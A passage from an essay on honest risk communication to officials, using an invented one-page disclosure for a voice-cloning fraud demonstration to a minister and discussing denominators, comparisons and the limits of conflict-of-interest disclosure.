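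Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a testing rule would delay each release by one month. If a late release doesn't push back the next one, the lead falls only to five months. If it does, the delays accumulate, and six releases would use up the lead. The picture of the drones is the same in both cases, so an official can't use it to tell which one applies.

### A disclosure for the minister

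Suppose an adviser wants to demonstrate voice cloning to the minister and has tested it on 80 volunteers' relatives. Before playing anything, the adviser hands over one page with the following information. The figures in this example are invented.

| What the page states | Objection it meets |
|---|---|
| **Attempts:** 40 calls with cloned voices, all counted. Another 12 practice calls, of which 2 worked, came first and are not in the total. | The minister may be hearing one lucky success. |
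| **Conditions:** Each clone used 30 seconds of public video. Relatives had agreed to take a test call at some point that month. Nobody asked them for money. | The test may have been easier or harder than real fraud. |
| **Rate:** 14 of the 40 relatives believed the caller (35 per cent, with a plausible range of 22 to 50). | A single case can't show how often the method works. |
| **Comparison:** An actor without software called the other 40 relatives and fooled 4. A computer chose who got which call. | A good mimic might do just as well. |
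| **Recordings:** The minister will hear one success and one failure, both drawn at random. | The adviser may have picked the most frightening call. |
| **Interest:** The adviser's firm sells call-screening software to banks. | The adviser may be hiding a motive. |
| **Limits:** About 40 in 100,000 people over 65 lost money to this fraud last year. The test doesn't show whether transfer delays would help. | Success in a test isn't the rate of harm in the world. |

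The page gives counts out of 40 for both kinds of call, because *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* advises communicators to keep the same denominator and reports that lay people understand frequencies better than percentages. It takes about a minute to read. The recording may still frighten the minister, but the minister will know that this kind of call worked 14 times in 40, compared with 4 times in 40 for a human mimic.

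The disclosure would satisfy most of the accounts of manipulation, because it gives the minister something to reflect on, corrects the most likely false belief and hides very little. It also covers what Keohane and his co-authors ask for, including the uncertainty. But it doesn't address the adviser's choice of subject. If fake text messages cost pensioners ten times as much as cloned voices, even a flawless demonstration of voice cloning would draw the minister's attention to the smaller problem. Only somebody who compares different frauds, probably a member of the minister's staff, would notice that. The minister should also see the page again on the day of the decision.

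The declaration of interest is probably the least effective line on the page. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. The counts will protect the minister more, especially if the adviser hands over all 80 recordings and lets the minister's staff choose which ones to play.
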